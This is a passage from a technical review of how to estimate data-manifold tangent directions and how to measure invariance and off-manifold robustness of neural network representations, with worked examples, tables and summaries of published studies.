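must be positive. The first term is the variance along the manifold, the second comes from curvature, measured by K, and the third from noise. In the example K is 2, so the expression becomes r²/3 − r⁴/45 − 0.02, which is positive for radii between about 0.25 and 3.9. The neighbourhoods in the table have radii of about 0.1, 1 and 6, so only the middle one qualifies. If the noise exceeded 0.79, no radius would work at all.

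With real data, the curvature and noise are unknown. One remedy is to use the largest neighbourhood in which the chosen directions still explain at least a set share of the variance, as *Principal Curvatures Estimation with Applications to Single Cell Data* (2025) does for surfaces. A 90 percent threshold would accept the middle row of the table and reject the other two.

Kohli, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Tangent Space Estimation via Laplacian Eigenvector Gradient Orthogonalization*, use the whole data set to estimate the tangent space at each point x. They link every example to its neighbours, find the functions that vary most slowly over the resulting graph, and take the main directions in which those functions change at x as the tangent directions. Noisy data fill a thin tube around the manifold. A function that varies across the tube must change over a very short distance,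 so the slowest functions vary almost entirely along the manifold. In their experiments, this method was much more robust to noise than local PCA.

Neither remedy helps when there are too few examples. Comparing one MNIST digit with 60,000 images to find its neighbours takes little computation, but the number of examples needed can grow exponentially with the dimension of the manifold. Rifai and colleagues raised this objection in 2011 and used local-PCA tangents for CIFAR-10 to illustrate the limits of relying on neighbours. For a photograph of an aeroplane, the closest photograph of another aeroplane may differ in background, viewpoint and colour, so the difference between them is not a small change to either image.

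### The Jacobian of an encoder

Rifai and colleagues instead took the tangent directions from a contractive autoencoder. The penalty on its Jacobian reduces its sensitivity to changes in the input, but it must still distinguish similar images to reconstruct them. It therefore stays sensitive mainly to the directions in which real images differ.

The tangent directions at x can be estimated from a singular value decomposition of the encoder's Jacobian at x. The decomposition gives a set of orthogonal input directions, each with a singular value that measures how much the encoder's output changes along it. The directions with singular values above a threshold are the estimated tangents. Each image takes roughly as much computation as one pass through a network layer for every direction kept.

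On MNIST, the resulting tangents were mostly small shifts and rotations, and on CIFAR-10 they seemed to correspond to changes in parts of objects. Rifai and colleagues also tested the tangents in a nearest-neighbour classifier with 1,000 labeled examples. Letting images move along their estimated tangents before measuring the distance between them raised accuracy from 86.9 to 88.7 percent on MNIST and from 25.4 to 26.5 percent on CIFAR-10. The tangents held some useful information, though the gain on CIFAR-10 was slight.

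The method depends on the encoder already being insensitive to normal directions. The encoder (a + 10n, s) from the previous section has singular values of about 10 and 1. The larger value corresponds to a direction that is almost pure noise, and the smaller to the style direction s, the only true tangent of the separate class manifolds. A threshold of 5 would therefore keep the noise and discard the style. For the same reason, an encoder's own Jacobian cannot serve as the reference when testing whether that encoder is off-manifold robust.

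### The derivatives of a decoder

As the numbers that a decoder receives (the code) vary, its images trace out a surface, and the rate at which every pixel changes with one number in the code is a tangent vector to it. With ten numbers in the code there are ten such vectors. If they form the columns of a matrix G, the tangent part of any small change δ is

G(GᵀG)⁻¹Gᵀδ,

and the rest of δ is normal.

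To estimate the tangent directions at an image x, one trains a decoder, finds the code whose decoded image is closest to x, and differentiates the decoder at that code. Computing the derivatives takes about one pass through the decoder per number in the code, but finding the closest code requires a search for each image. Stutz and colleagues used ten-number codes and trained a separate encoder and decoder for each class so that movement along one class's surface could not lead into another class.

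The estimate describes the decoder's surface, which may differ from the data manifold. Stutz and colleagues note that some of their generated letters were irregular and that the generator clearly limited the quality of their results on face photographs. Even a surface very close to the data can have the wrong tangents. Suppose a decoder for the curve y = x²/2 adds a ripple, 0.01 × sin(100x). The decoded curve is never more than 0.01 too high or too low, but its tangent at x = 0 is off by 45 degrees. A low reconstruction error therefore does not show that the derivatives are accurate.

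### Diffusion and flow models

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step. They learn the score, the direction in which the density of noisy images rises fastest. Just off the manifold, this direction points almost straight back to it, so it is nearly normal to the manifold.

*A Deep Generative Approach to Stratified Learning* (2026) describes a method that Stanczuk and colleagues used in 2024 to find the tangent directions at a data point x. They add a little noise to x many times, compute the score at each noisy copy, and stack the scores in a matrix. The leading singular vectors span the normal directions, and the remaining directions are tangent. An MNIST digit with 15 tangent directions has 769 normal directions, so the method needs at least 769 scores.

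Tangent directions can also be estimated from the score's Jacobian, whose eigenvalues are small in tangent directions and large in normal directions. But *Be Tangential to Manifold* (2025) points out that with no noise added, the learned score is usually unreliable off the manifold. In a test with a curve in two dimensions, *GeoEdit* (2026) found that tangents estimated from samples were more accurate than those from a model's Jacobian. The estimated dimension also fell as the model removed noise, so an estimate is hard to interpret without the noise level at which it was made.

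A flow-matching model learns a velocity for every position and time, and uses it to move a random starting point at time t = 0 to a finished image at t = 1. In *Flow Matching from Viewpoint of Proximal Operators*, Fukumizu, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied an idealised model that pairs starting points and images optimally. They proved that when a small perturbation is made at time t₀, the part normal to the data manifold shrinks by the factor (1 − t)/(1 − t₀), while the tangent part settles at a nonzero size. By t = 0.99, the normal part has shrunk to 4 percent of its original size if the perturbation was made at t = 0.75, and to about 1 percent if it was made near the start.

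They tested this on MNIST. After training a model, they added random vectors of length 2.0 to a starting point, ran the model to t = 0.99 and subtracted the unperturbed result. All the perturbed images they show are still valid digits, and the changes lie along the edges of the strokes. Principal component analysis of the changes found that 24 of the 784 dimensions held 95 percent of the variance. When they added the perturbation at t = 0.75, the number of dimensions rose to 181 because the model had less time to remove the normal part, not because the manifold had gained dimensions.

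A similar experiment on CIFAR-10 by Fukumizu and colleagues also gives a way to extract tangents. They computed the leading singular vectors of the derivative of the whole map from starting point to image. Moving the starting point along the first three changed the shape of an aeroplane or the front of a car, while random moves of the same length left the images almost unchanged. The random moves are weak evidence of contraction, and less informative than the MNIST ranks, because they were only 0.01 per pixel on a scale from −1 to 1 and would be hard to see even if the map did not shrink them at all.

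The main drawback of these methods is that they require a trained model, which had about 57.8 million parameters for CIFAR-10. Training can also bias the result. On a simple circle, models trained on small batches of examples contracted normal perturbations less than the theory predicts.

### Choosing the number of dimensions

All of these methods except the first need a number of tangent directions, d, or a threshold that determines it. Local PCA usually keeps the fewest directions that explain a set share of the variance. Other estimators use only distances between points. The maximum-likelihood method estimates d from how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance, and TwoNN estimates it from the ratio of the distances to each point's second and first nearest neighbours.

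Estimators of intrinsic dimension give widely different results. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) applied eight estimators to 698 pictures of a sculpted face, which vary in two camera angles and one lighting direction, and to 6,742 MNIST images of the digit 1. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) used artificial manifolds of known dimension, including one of dimension 70.

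| Estimator | Face pictures (believed 3) | MNIST 1s (believed 8 to 11) | Artificial data (known to be 70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local PCA | 10.1 | 15.4 | 71.0 |
| Maximum likelihood | 4.3 | 9.0 | 35.7 |
| TwoNN | 3.5 | 13.0 | 40.2 |

Local PCA tends to count curvature as extra dimensions, while distance-based methods greatly underestimate the dimension when it is high. Because the distance-based methods share this bias, agreement among them is poor evidence that their estimates are right. In the 2025 survey, a version of PCA that corrects for curvature estimated a dimension of 84.7 for the 1s.

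Trained networks do not settle how many tangent directions the data manifold has. In Fukumizu and colleagues' MNIST model, about 100 directions showed little contraction at t = 0.98, about four times the 24 that held most of the variance in their other test. Rifai and colleagues used 15 tangents for MNIST because that number gave the best classifier on held-out data.

If the chosen dimension d is too small, some genuine variation counts as off-manifold, and an encoder that responds to differences in handwriting looks fragile. A value that is too large counts some noise as tangent, which makes a fragile encoder look more robust than it is. Repeating the measurement with several values, such as 10, 25 and 100 for MNIST, is safer because it shows whether the conclusion depends on d.

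### How large a tangent step can be

The distance a tangent step can go before the manifold curves away depends on the manifold's reach, τ. The reach is the largest distance such that every point closer than that to the manifold has a single nearest point on it. A circle's reach is its radius. Two parts of a manifold that nearly touch also make the reach small, even if both are flat.

If another genuine input lies at distance ε from x, its distance from the tangent plane at x is at most ε²/(2τ), where τ is the manifold's reach. To keep this bound to at most a tenth of ε, a step along the tangent plane must be no longer than 0.2τ. A perturbation normal to the manifold can be longer, but beyond length τ, the genuine input nearest to the perturbed point may no longer be x.

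Noise sets a lower limit on the length of a meaningful normal perturbation. If scanning adds an error of 0.01 to each of 784 pixels, genuine images scatter about 0.28 from the ideal surface. A normal perturbation shorter than that resembles this scatter, so calling it off-manifold has little meaning. Using the same length for tangent and normal steps therefore makes sense only if 0.2τ exceeds 0.28, which requires a reach τ above 1.4.

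### Testing an estimator on a known manifold

An estimator's errors can be hard to notice, so it is worth testing it on data whose tangents are known. Stutz and colleagues built such a dataset, called FONTS, from the letters A to J in 1,000 Google fonts. It has 960,000 training images and 40,000 test images, each 28 by 28 pixels. A program shifts each letter by up to 0.2 in normalised image coordinates, shears it by up to 0.5, scales it by a factor between 0.75 and 1.15, and rotates it by up to 90 degrees either way. Every step of the program is differentiable, so its derivatives for a given letter and font are the exact tangent vectors.

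One can score an estimator by giving it only the images and comparing its directions with the true ones. *Estimation of Riemannian Quantities from Noisy Data via Density Derivatives* (2026), which tests estimators on a noisy ring-shaped surface, uses the sine of the largest angle between the two sets of directions. This sine is 0.043 in the local-PCA example above. An estimate that gets nine of ten directions exactly right but misses the tenth completely scores 1, the worst value. The average squared cosine is a useful second measure because it would be 0.9 for the same estimate.

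The joint settings of a robot arm can also form a known manifold. *Exploring the Intrinsic Geometry of Diffusion Models with Constrained Inverse Kinematics* (2026) studies a six-joint arm with one coordinate of its position fixed, which leaves a five-dimensional set of joint settings.

Koulakis and Seibold made the most detailed study of this kind. They generated dSprites shapes at 16 values each of size, orientation and two position coordinates, 196,608 images in all, and computed tangents from differences between neighbours on this grid. They did the same for photographs of 20 objects with three varying factors. The approach is practical only up to four or five dimensions, because a grid with ten factors would need about a trillion images. A finer grid does not always help, because at a fixed image resolution, neighbouring images end up differing mainly in how the shape falls on the pixels,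 and estimates of curvature amplify this effect.

They then fitted flat patches to subsets of the data, much like local PCA, and measured how the worst error fell as the number of examples n grew. It fell roughly as n^(−1/d), which is slower than the best theoretical rate, n^(−2/(2 + d)). At the observed rate, halving the error takes 16 times as many examples in four dimensions and about 1,000 times as many in ten. A common type of autoencoder did no better, and its error fell comparatively little as n grew. These results concern the position of the surface, and they compare only rates of improvement because Koulakis and Seibold fitted the constants in the theoretical formulas to the data.

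The shapes' curvature rose and their reach fell in the deeper layers of the autoencoder, so a step small enough to count as tangent in pixel space may be too large in a hidden layer. Anyone who perturbs a hidden representation has to estimate the geometry again at that layer.

For real data, one can at least check whether an estimated manifold separates images that should be on it from images that should not. Stutz and colleagues did this for EMNIST characters. They took the 50 nearest neighbours of a test image, kept all 50 directions from the image to them, and measured how far adversarial examples lay from the resulting flat patch. For ordinary adversarial examples, this distance was almost the full length of the perturbation, but that alone shows little, because a random perturbation would keep 97 percent of its length after 50 of the 784 directions were removed. It is more convincing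 that adversarial examples they generated with a decoder, to stay near the manifold, lay clearly closer to the patch. On FONTS, where the manifold is exact, the nearest genuine image to an ordinary adversarial example was almost always the original.

Another check is to subtract x from a close neighbour, a real image that was not used in the estimate, and compute the share of the squared difference that lies in the estimated tangent directions. With 15 directions out of 784, a random difference would give about 2 percent, and a good estimate should give far more. Adding directions can only raise this share, so it is useful for comparing estimators with the same number of directions, d, but not for choosing d.

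## Measuring invariance to within-class variation

The simplest measure of invariance compares the scatter of a representation within each class with the distance between classes. It requires only genuine inputs with labels, not tangent directions. Other measures quantify how the representation responds to specified transformations, how much style information it retains, or how it behaves in the worst case on the manifold. These measures can give conflicting results for the same encoder, so the choice between them depends on the representation's intended use.

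### Scatter within and between classes

The scatter ratio takes four steps.

1. Run the encoder on labeled inputs that played no part in its training.
2. Average the representations in each class to get the class means, then average the class means to get the overall centre.
3. Compute the within-class scatter, which is the average squared distance from a representation to its class mean, and the between-class scatter, which is the average squared distance from a class mean to the centre.
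4. Divide the within-class scatter by the between-class scatter.

Suppose the representation is a single number, with class means at −1 and +1 and a variance of 0.04 within each class. The centre is 0, the between-class scatter is 1 and the ratio of within-class to between-class scatter is 0.04. Multiplying the representation by 10 raises the within-class scatter to 4 and the between-class scatter to 100, so the ratio is still 0.04.

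Xu and Liu (2023), in *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks*, compare this ratio with several alternatives, including their own Variability Collapse Index:

VCI = 1 − Tr[Σ_T⁺ Σ_B] / rank(Σ_B).

Here Σ_B is the covariance matrix of the class means, and Σ_T is the covariance matrix of all the representations. The ⁺ marks an inverse that leaves out directions without variance, Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, and the rank is the number of independent directions in which the class means differ. An index of 0 means no scatter interferes with separating the classes. In the example, the index is 1 − 1/1.04, or about 0.038.

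The two measures can differ widely when the representation has several coordinates. One example is the encoder (a, s) from the invented data, where a is the class and s is the style. If s is spread evenly between −1 and 1, style adds a variance of 1/3 at right angles to the line between the class means. The scatter ratio is then 0.33, but the VCI is 0. Xu and Liu derived the VCI from the smallest error a linear classifier can reach, and a linear classifier can ignore s.

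*Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) also leaves out variance in directions that the classifier does not use, on the grounds that counting it would penalise a representation whose classes are well separated. That is reasonable for judging a classifier, but the plain ratio is better for a program that finds similar images by distance, because every coordinate affects the distance.

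Xu and Liu trained ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. During training, the within-class scatter along the directions that separate the class means fell steadily, while the scatter in all other directions kept growing.

Another common measure, fuzziness, divides the within-class covariance by the covariance of the class means, direction by direction. It is numerically fragile. In the same network, the smallest of the 999 eigenvalues of the class-mean covariance was about 0.002, and dividing by it multiplies any within-class scatter in that direction by about 500.

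All these measures are averages, so they can hide rare failures. Suppose one class has its point at −1 and the other at +1, and 99 percent of each class lands exactly on its own point while the other 1 percent lands on the opposite point. The scatter ratio is about 0.04, the same as for mild scatter that causes no errors.

### Radius, dimension and capacity of class manifolds

A large scatter may come from a few long directions or from many short ones. Kuoch, Chou and colleagues, in *Probing Biological and Artificial Neural Networks with Task-dependent Neural Manifolds*, measure the two separately and combine them into a capacity, which expresses how many class manifolds a linear classifier can separate per dimension of the representation. Capacity lies between 0 and 2 and is approximately

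α ≈ (1 + 1/R²) / D,

where R is the radius of a class manifold relative to its centre's distance from the origin, and D is its effective number of dimensions. With R = 1 and D = 10, the capacity is 0.2. Halving the dimension raises it to 0.4, and halving the radius instead raises it to 0.5. The approximation fails for very small manifolds, because the formula has no upper limit.

Kuoch and colleagues compared ten versions of ResNet-50, three trained with labels and seven without. The test images showed 64 objects at varying sizes, positions and rotations. In the later layers, the networks trained with labels had class manifolds with smaller radii and lower dimension, and therefore higher capacity.

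Capacity does not measure how the manifolds are oriented relative to one another. In the networks trained without labels, the manifolds of different classes were larger but more nearly parallel, as they would be if changing an object's size moved the representation in the same direction for every object. Stronger alignment was associated with lower error when a linear model predicted such properties from the representation. A representation can therefore have low capacity and still encode within-class variation in a well-organised way.

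### Response to chosen transformations

Scatter combines all the variation in the sample. To test a single entry on the "ignore" list, such as rotation up to 15 degrees, one can apply that change and see whether the representation changes. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues, 2023) does this for each unit in a network, recording the unit's outputs in a table with one row per image and one column per transformation.

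| | No rotation | 5 degrees | 10 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Image 2 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

In this invented table, rotating an image produces a variance of 1 within each row, and changing the image produces a variance of 18 within each column. Quiroga and colleagues divide the average row variance by the average column variance, which gives 0.056 here. A value of 0 means that the transformation doesn't change the unit's response, and a value of 1 means that it changes the response as much as a different image does.

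Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, apply the same idea to a whole representation. They average the representations of an image's transformed copies and measure how far each copy's representation lies from that average. They divide this distance by the mean distance between the representations of different images. Their tests used 50 images in eight orientations for the numerator and 200 images for the denominator.

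The result can depend on the distance measure. On rotated digits, networks with rotation built into their design were more invariant than ordinary networks by straight-line distance, but less invariant by the angle between representations. Kvinge and colleagues suggest that the ordinary networks may have spread unrelated images further apart, which lowers the ratio without reducing the response to rotation. Reporting the numerator and denominator separately would show whether this happened.

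The choice of layer to test also matters. Kvinge and colleagues prove that if a representation is exactly invariant, so is every output computed from it, but an output can be invariant even when the representation is not. Testing only the final output is therefore not enough for someone who plans to reuse the representation for another task.

These methods cover only transformations that a program can apply. The method of Kvinge and colleagues also requires the transformations to form a group, meaning that applying any two in a row has the same effect as applying a single one from the set, and each can be undone. Rotations meet this requirement, but replacing the background of a photograph does not.

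### Style probes

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that learns to predict a property from a representation while the encoder stays fixed. A style probe for handwriting might predict slant, stroke width or the writer's identity. Researchers train it on the representations of some images, test it on those of others and compare its accuracy with guessing. A separate probe should be trained for each class, because if people slant their 7s more than their 0s, a probe trained on all digits together could predict slant from the class alone.

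A successful probe shows that the representation contains information about style, but the classifier may not use it. In the next table, the classifier again takes the sign of the first coordinate, and the probe predicts s within one class.

| Encoder | Scatter ratio | VCI | Style probe | Style in the representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | 0 | 0 | No better than guessing | Absent |
| (a, s) | 0.33 | 0 | Recovers s exactly | Present but unused |
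| (a, 0.001s) | 0.0000003 | 0 | Recovers s exactly | Present but unused |
| (a + 0.5s) | 0.083 | 0.077 | Recovers s exactly | Present and affects the score |

The output of the encoder (a, 0.001s) hardly moves when the style changes, yet the probe recovers the style perfectly. A probe measures whether information is available, even if the output moves very little when that information changes. It is therefore the right test for a handwriting examiner, who needs the style information, or for someone who wants to be sure that a representation does not reveal who wrote a digit. It is a poor test of whether a mail sorter's representation is stable when the style changes.

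One can test whether a classifier uses the style by changing the style and measuring how the classifier's score changes. The score stays constant for (a, s) but changes by as much as 1 for (a + 0.5s), even though the answer is always correct.

A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a linear probe can miss information that a more flexible one would find. For example, if an encoder records only s², a linear probe trained to predict s cannot tell a strong slant from a weak one, although one trained to predict s² would succeed. It is therefore worth trying several probes and several descriptions of style before concluding that a style is absent.

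### The worst case on the manifold

An encoder may ignore most slants but fail on one unusual combination of slant, size and stroke width, which has to be found by searching. *Manitest* (Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) looks for the smallest combination of shifts, rotations and changes of scale that changes a classifier's predicted class. It measures the size of a combination along the manifold, by adding up small pixel differences over a path of transformed images. The search spreads outwards over a grid, in steps of half a pixel, nine degrees and 0.1 in scale, until the predicted class changes. Computing time grows exponentially with the number of parameters, and the method is intended for six at most. Fawzi and Frossard found that two classifiers with similar accuracy can have different invariance scores.

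When within-class variation can't be listed, Stutz and colleagues instead search the latent codes of a generative model. Their attack takes a classifier f and an image x with label y, and has five steps.

1. Use the encoder for class y to find the code z of the image.
2. Add a small random change ζ to the code and decode the result into an image.
3. Compute the classifier's loss on the decoded image and its gradient with respect to ζ.
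4. Adjust ζ to raise the loss, keeping each of its entries between −0.3 and 0.3 and each entry of the whole code between −2 and 2.
5. Repeat until the classifier's answer changes or 40 steps have passed, then start again from another random change, five times in all.

Stutz and colleagues attacked 2,500 test images in this way. The usual summary is the success rate, the share of correctly classified images for which the search finds an error.

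An unrestricted search could turn a 5 into a 6, and a classifier that then answers "6" has made no mistake. The definition of an on-manifold adversarial example rules this out. If x̃ is the changed image, it requires that

f(x̃) ≠ y, but p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other label y′,

where p is the true probability of a label given the image. The classifier has to be wrong while the original label remains the most likely one.

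Nobody knows p for real images, so Stutz and colleagues rely on their class-specific encoders and decoders to enforce the condition. The decoder for the digit 1 may still produce an image that most people would read as a 7, so it helps to have people label a sample of the successful attacks. Decoding also changes an image slightly even when ζ is 0, so an error should count against invariance only if the classifier labels the unperturbed decoded image correctly.

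The attack can test a representation instead of an answer if its search maximises the distance between the representations of the decoded images before and after the change. For the encoder (a, s), no change of style alters the answer, but this search would find changes that move the representation by up to 2.

### Certified guarantees

A certificate proves that no error exists within a stated set of changes, whereas a search can miss errors that do exist. The most common method for large networks is randomized smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and returns the class that the network predicts most often. If p is a lower bound on the probability of that class and σ is the standard deviation of the noise, no change shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the smoothed classifier's prediction, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. When the network predicts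 the same class for all of 100 noisy copies, p is at least 0.933 with 99.9 percent confidence, so the certified radius is 1.5σ.

Ordinary smoothing adds noise equally in all directions, almost all of which are normal to the manifold. From 2020 onwards, several groups instead certified robustness to a specified list of transformations. Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, derive the noise directions from the data. For each input, they find 500 neighbours, apply local PCA and add noise along each principal direction in proportion to the neighbours' spread in that direction.

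The certified region is then an ellipsoid. With σ = 0.5 and complete agreement among 100 samples, its radius is 0.75 times the neighbours' standard deviation. The ellipsoid extends 1.5 in a direction where the neighbours' variance is 4, but only 0.075 where it is 0.01.

Niazi and colleagues tested manifold smoothing on a network that detects smiles in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. At σ = 1, the network classified 86 of 100 test images correctly with a certificate, compared with 45 under ordinary smoothing. But at that σ, the noise was about 388 units long in ordinary smoothing and about 60 in manifold smoothing. The next table shows how much of the advantage remains when the noise lengths match.

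| Noise at σ = 1 | Correct and certified |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, all directions | 45 percent |
| All directions, same length as manifold noise | 47 percent |
| Neighbours' directions only, same length, equal variance | 82 percent |
| Manifold smoothing | 86 percent |

Most of the gain comes from restricting the noise to the neighbours' directions. Scaling the noise by their spread accounts for only four more images in this test.

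The guarantee holds only for noise whose shape is fixed at the original image x. If someone submits a changed image z, the system finds the neighbours of z and uses noise of a different shape, so the certificate for x does not cover its answer.

A more serious problem is that the method ignores class when choosing neighbours. Niazi and colleagues list altered smiles among the changes their noise produces, on a task where the smile is the label. A certificate that covers such a change may guarantee that the classifier's answer stays the same even though the correct answer has changed. Choosing neighbours from the same class would partly fix this, and Stutz and colleagues used class-specific decoders for the same reason.

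### Transformations across categories

Many developers include a transformation in training, then judge invariance to it by accuracy on transformed images. Zaidi, Boix and colleagues (2020), in *Is Robustness To Transformations Driven by Invariant Neural Representations?*, tested whether this is justified. They trained image networks to recognise people's faces or ImageNet objects. Some categories appeared in training both with and without a transformation such as blur, and the rest only without it. They then measured accuracy on new transformed images from both groups of categories.

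They also measured invariance in individual units. If a unit's output is u for an image and v for the transformed image, its score for that image is

1 − |u − v| / (u + v).

Outputs of 0.8 and 0.6 give about 0.86. The average includes only images for which the unit is active, meaning its output exceeds 5 or 10 percent of its maximum, depending on the data set. Zaidi and colleagues chose these thresholds so that switching off all the inactive units reduced accuracy by only about 1 percent.

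When only a few categories appeared transformed in training, the networks classified transformed images from those categories with close to 100 percent accuracy, but their units showed almost no invariance to the transformation. The networks had learned to use the transformation as a clue to the category. For example, if only three people's photographs are blurred in training, a network can learn that a blurred photograph shows one of those three. The networks mostly mistook blurred images of everyone else for people in the blurred group.

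As the networks saw more categories transformed, their invariance and their accuracy on categories they had never seen transformed both rose. The two were correlated for every transformation tested. This is good evidence that accuracy on unseen combinations is the better sign of invariance, but it does not fully establish the cause, because adding transformed categories may also have changed the networks in other ways. Transfer was weakest for rotations of 90 and 180 degrees, at only a few percent.

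These results concern insensitivity in general, because blur and added noise are not differences among genuine photographs. The design works equally well for within-class variation. For example, one could train a digit classifier on the digits 0 to 4 drawn with both thick and thin strokes and 5 to 9 drawn only with thin strokes, then test it on thick 8s.

### Invariances that two models share

Someone who replaces one model with another may want to know whether the new one ignores the same changes. To measure this, *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2022) introduced STIR. For each image x, the method starts from random pixels and adjusts them until a reference model gives the resulting image x′ almost the same representation as x. It then compares the other model's representations of x and x′.

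The comparison uses centered kernel alignment (CKA), an index that is 1 when two sets of representations differ at most in rotation and overall scale. Researchers more often use CKA to compare two models' representations of the same ordinary images, but that does not test what either model ignores. Nanda and colleagues trained pairs of CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their random starting weights.

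| Pair of networks | CKA on ordinary images | STIR, in each direction |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.97 | 0.61 and 0.56 |
| Adversarial training | 0.94 | 0.93 and 0.94 |

The standard networks arranged ordinary images almost identically but were invariant to different changes. Nanda and colleagues instead searched for images that the reference model represented identically and the other model represented as differently as possible. The score fell below 0.1 for both pairs of networks, so even the adversarially trained networks shared few invariances in the worst case.

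STIR is asymmetric because one model may be invariant to every change that another is, and to more. For example, a model that gives every input the same representation shares all the invariances of any other model, but the other model need not share all of its invariances. A high score therefore does not show that either model is useful.

STIR does not isolate within-class variation, because its search starts from random pixels and nothing keeps it near real images. Searching over the codes of a class-specific decoder, as in the attack by Stutz and colleagues, would restrict the comparison to changes that stay close to the manifold.

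### Common errors

Invariance should be measured on new images as well as training images, because a network can map every training image of a class to nearly the same point, a tendency known as neural collapse, and still scatter new images widely. *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (2021) therefore reports scatter separately for training images, test images of the same classes and images of new classes. For handwriting, the test images should also come from new writers. Fawzi and Frossard averaged their scores over training images, and Nanda and colleagues also used training images, so neither set of figures measures invariance on new images.

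**Comparing raw distances across layers.** Raw distances can mislead when compared across layers, because the scale of a layer is partly arbitrary. As Zaidi and colleagues point out, multiplying a unit's output by any factor and dividing the weights that follow by the same factor leaves what the network does unchanged. Suppose a change of slant moves the representation by 0.5 at layer 3 and by 5 at layer 8, while unrelated images are 2 apart at layer 3 and 100 apart at layer 8. Relative to the distances between unrelated images, the movements are 0.25 and 0.05, so layer 8 is the more invariant of the two even though its raw movement is ten times as large.

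**Mistaking a constant representation for an invariant one.** A representation that is the same for every input has no within-class scatter, but it is useless. Its scatter ratio is 0/0, which software may report as 0. Quiroga and colleagues assign a value of 1, not 0, to units that never respond. Kvinge and colleagues found a milder case in untrained networks with random weights. When change under rotation was measured without dividing by the distance between different images, the outputs of these networks changed far less than those of trained networks. In the layer before the output, where the measure included that division, the untrained networks were clearly less invariant. A simple safeguard is to train a second probe to predict the class from the same representation, and to trust a low invariance score only if that probe succeeds.

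## Measuring off-manifold robustness and comparing the two

Genuine images don't show how an encoder behaves away from the data manifold. Measuring off-manifold robustness therefore requires altered images, or derivatives that predict the encoder's response to them. The simplest alteration is random noise.

### Response to random noise

The basic measurement takes four steps.

1. Choose a noise size σ for each pixel, such as the one listed under "resist" in the specification.
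2. Add several independent draws of Gaussian noise to each test image.
3. Average the squared distance between the representations of the noisy and original images.
4. Divide by the average squared distance between the representations of unrelated images.

The scale is the same as for chosen transformations, where 0 means no movement and 1 means as much movement as a different image would cause.

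Plain noise is almost entirely normal to the manifold, as the speckle example showed. Its squared size averages σ² in every direction, so with 784 pixels and 15 tangent directions, only 15/784 of the total, about 1.9 percent, is tangent.

Most of an encoder's response to the noise can still come from the tangent part, so an encoder that records handwriting in detail can look fragile off the manifold. Suppose an encoder's output moves by 10 for each unit of change in a tangent direction and by 1 for each unit in a normal direction. The average squared response is then 15 × 100σ² = 1,500σ² from the tangent part and 769σ² from the normal part, so 1.9 percent of the noise causes 66 percent of the response.

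Projecting the noise onto the normal directions removes this error. If the columns of a matrix T are perpendicular tangent vectors of length 1, the normal part of a noise vector η is η − TTᵀη. The projection shortens the noise by only about 1 percent, but in the example it cuts the squared response from 2,269σ² to 769σ².

Clipping can also distort the result. Software often resets pixel values below 0 to 0, which removes the negative half of the noise from a black background. With σ = 0.28, on average the background brightens by 0.11 and the noise there loses half its squared length. Measuring the size of the noise after clipping is safer than relying on the chosen σ.

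For transformers, the type of network behind most language models, *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (Haris, Zhang and Yoshida, 2026) proposes measuring robustness to noise applied to all input coordinates at once, partly because an older measure, average sensitivity, does not extend naturally to real-valued inputs.

### The Jacobian's norm and singular values

For small noise, the average squared response is σ² times the sum of the Jacobian's squared entries. This sum is the square of the Jacobian's Frobenius norm, so the norm predicts the response to any small σ. The squared norm can be estimated without computing the whole Jacobian, by multiplying the Jacobian by random vectors and averaging the squared lengths of the results. Current software can compute each product directly. Multiplying the Jacobian by each of the 15 tangent vectors gives the tangent share, and the rest is the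 normal share.

In their 2011 paper on contractive autoencoders, Rifai and colleagues compared the norm with the error of classifiers built on each representation. On MNIST, the contractive autoencoder had an average norm of 0.00007 and a classifier error of 1.14 percent, compared with 0.00175 and 1.78 percent for an ordinary autoencoder. A smaller norm did not always go with a lower error. An autoencoder trained to restore deleted pixels had a larger norm but a lower error than one with a penalty on its weights.

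A small norm may mean only that the encoder's units are saturated. In these encoders, each unit's output h lies between 0 and 1, and its contribution to the squared norm is proportional to (h(1 − h))². This factor is 0.0625 at h = 0.5 but 0.0023 at h = 0.95. In the contractive autoencoder, 86 percent of the units were below 0.05 or above 0.95. Such units barely respond to a tiny change in the input, but a larger change may still switch them.

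The singular values show how the sensitivity is distributed. The largest gives the strongest response to a small step of length 1, and the sum of their squares is the squared norm. Chung and Kim (2026), in *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations*, summarise their spread with an effective rank,

(σ₁ + σ₂ + …)² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …),

where σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the singular values. Four equal values give a rank of 4, while 10, 1, 1 and 1 give 1.6. Since the full Jacobian of a large encoder is impractical to compute, they estimated the leading values from products with random directions.

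They applied this to 26 pretrained image encoders. On images of pure noise, the untrained versions of these networks had an effective rank of about 31 and the trained versions averaged 18, so training concentrated their sensitivity in fewer directions. On real photographs, encoders with a higher rank did better at matching pictures by which shape was in which position, with a correlation of 0.69. However, 21 of the 26 scored below the 25 percent expected from guessing, so much of the correlation comes from differences among models that failed the task. A separate test on captioned photographs is more convincing, and also gave a correlation of 0.69 across 13 versions of CLIP, OpenAI's model trained on pictures and their captions.

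Effective rank does not measure robustness. Multiplying the Jacobian by 100 makes the encoder 100 times as sensitive but leaves the rank unchanged, and the rank does not show whether the sensitive directions are tangent or normal to the data manifold. The result is a reason to be cautious about reducing sensitivity in every direction, because an encoder that responds to few directions may lose information about how a scene is arranged.

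### Contraction curves

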